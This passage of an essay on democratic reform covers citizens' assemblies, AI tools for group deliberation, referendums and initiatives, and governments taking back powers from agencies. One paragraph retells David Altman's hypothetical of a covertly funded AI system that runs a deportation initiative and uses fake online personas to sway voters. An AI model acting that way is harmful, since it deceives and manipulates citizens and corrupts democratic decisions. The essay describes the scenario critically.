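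Disagreement is a better test, as it was for the British monarch. When Macron disagreed with the French convention, he usually got his way. The Irish case is harder to judge, because the government was already under pressure to hold a referendum. The assembly probably affected how far the new law went, and it let politicians support a position that many had considered too risky, but voters made the change binding.

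Ireland's later experience shows how much depends on what happens between an assembly's recommendation and the referendum. An assembly on gender equality recommended replacing an article of the constitution about women's duties in the home with a duty on the state to support care. The government put a weaker wording to voters in March 2024, and about 74 per cent rejected it. The result doesn't show what they thought of the assembly's own proposal.

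Giving assemblies the final decision would remove this problem, but the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else would then have to obey people they had not chosen and could not dismiss. An assembly followed by a binding referendum avoids both problems, provided politicians don't control the wording or set an unusually high threshold. In 2005, 58 per cent of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly had designed. The provincial government had required 60 per cent, so the old system stayed.

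### AI that helps groups find agreement

Assemblies are small partly because a large group can't hold one conversation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that might help. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Members criticised the statements predicted to rank highest, and the system wrote a revised version. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. However, the mediators were other participants, so a skilled professional might have done better.

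Later projects have used AI on a larger scale, mostly to sort opinions. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them. Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to group and summarise the results. More than 2,300 ideas had support from over 80 per cent of those who voted on them. That much agreement is encouraging in a divided country, but people can support 2,300 ideas without having to choose between them, and officials still decide which to pay for.

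*Work in Progress* (2026), a paper by Geoff Mulgan and Alex Fischer for the British think tank Demos, collects more than 50 democratic innovations from over 25 countries and calls for investment in tools that help societies think together. Such tools could let thousands of people deliberate as 99 citizens did in Ireland, but would not give them any more power over what the government did next.

### Referendums when campaigning is cheap

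Referendums can give the public that power, although Achen and Bartels are sceptical of them, complaining that Californians have used them to cut taxes in ways that damaged public services. A majority can also use a referendum to deny others the vote, as Swiss men did in 1959. Citizens' initiatives give the public further control because people can put a question to a vote even if every party wants to avoid it.

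The political scientist David Altman has long regarded initiatives as "safety valves" for discontent, but in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) he fears that AI will make them too easy to launch and too frequent. He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system with hidden funding finds public anger about immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportations and runs the signature campaign, doing in days work that once took activists years. Fake online personas posing as mothers and retired soldiers argue for the proposal, and it passes with 58 per cent of the vote.

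Altman's evidence that this has begun is weak. He includes the Brexit vote of 2016 among his early warnings, years before today's language models, and AI persuasion has so far had little visible effect on election results. His point about the effort of collecting signatures is stronger. That effort used to show that many people cared enough about a proposal to work for it. If software does most of the work, the same number of signatures is weaker evidence of public feeling.

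He proposes watermarks on AI content, publicly run AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms. These might reduce deception, but they would not make signatures harder to collect. Legislators could raise the number required, which Switzerland has kept at 100,000 since the late 1970s although its electorate has grown by nearly half. But a higher number would also hurt volunteers who don't use AI, so it might be better to have a citizens' assembly examine each proposal before the vote. Oregon has done this with small panels, which publish a page of findings in the official voters' guide.

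### Taking powers back from agencies

Elected politicians can also take back decisions they gave away, which is fairly simple where an ordinary law is enough. In 2018 New Zealand's Labour-led government told the central bank to consider employment as well as inflation. A new government removed the employment goal in December 2023, two months after winning an election. Voters who cared about the bank's goal had a real choice between the parties, although the bank kept its independence throughout.

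In March 2025, Britain's government went further and announced that it would abolish NHS England, which ran the health service day to day, to bring the service "back into democratic control". Ministers will find it harder to blame someone else for long waiting lists. But they could already set NHS England's goals and budget, so they gain less formal control than the phrase suggests. They also planned to cut about half of the combined staff of NHS England and the health department. If too many of the people who understand the service leave, ministers may find it harder to change what hospitals do, even with more authority over them.
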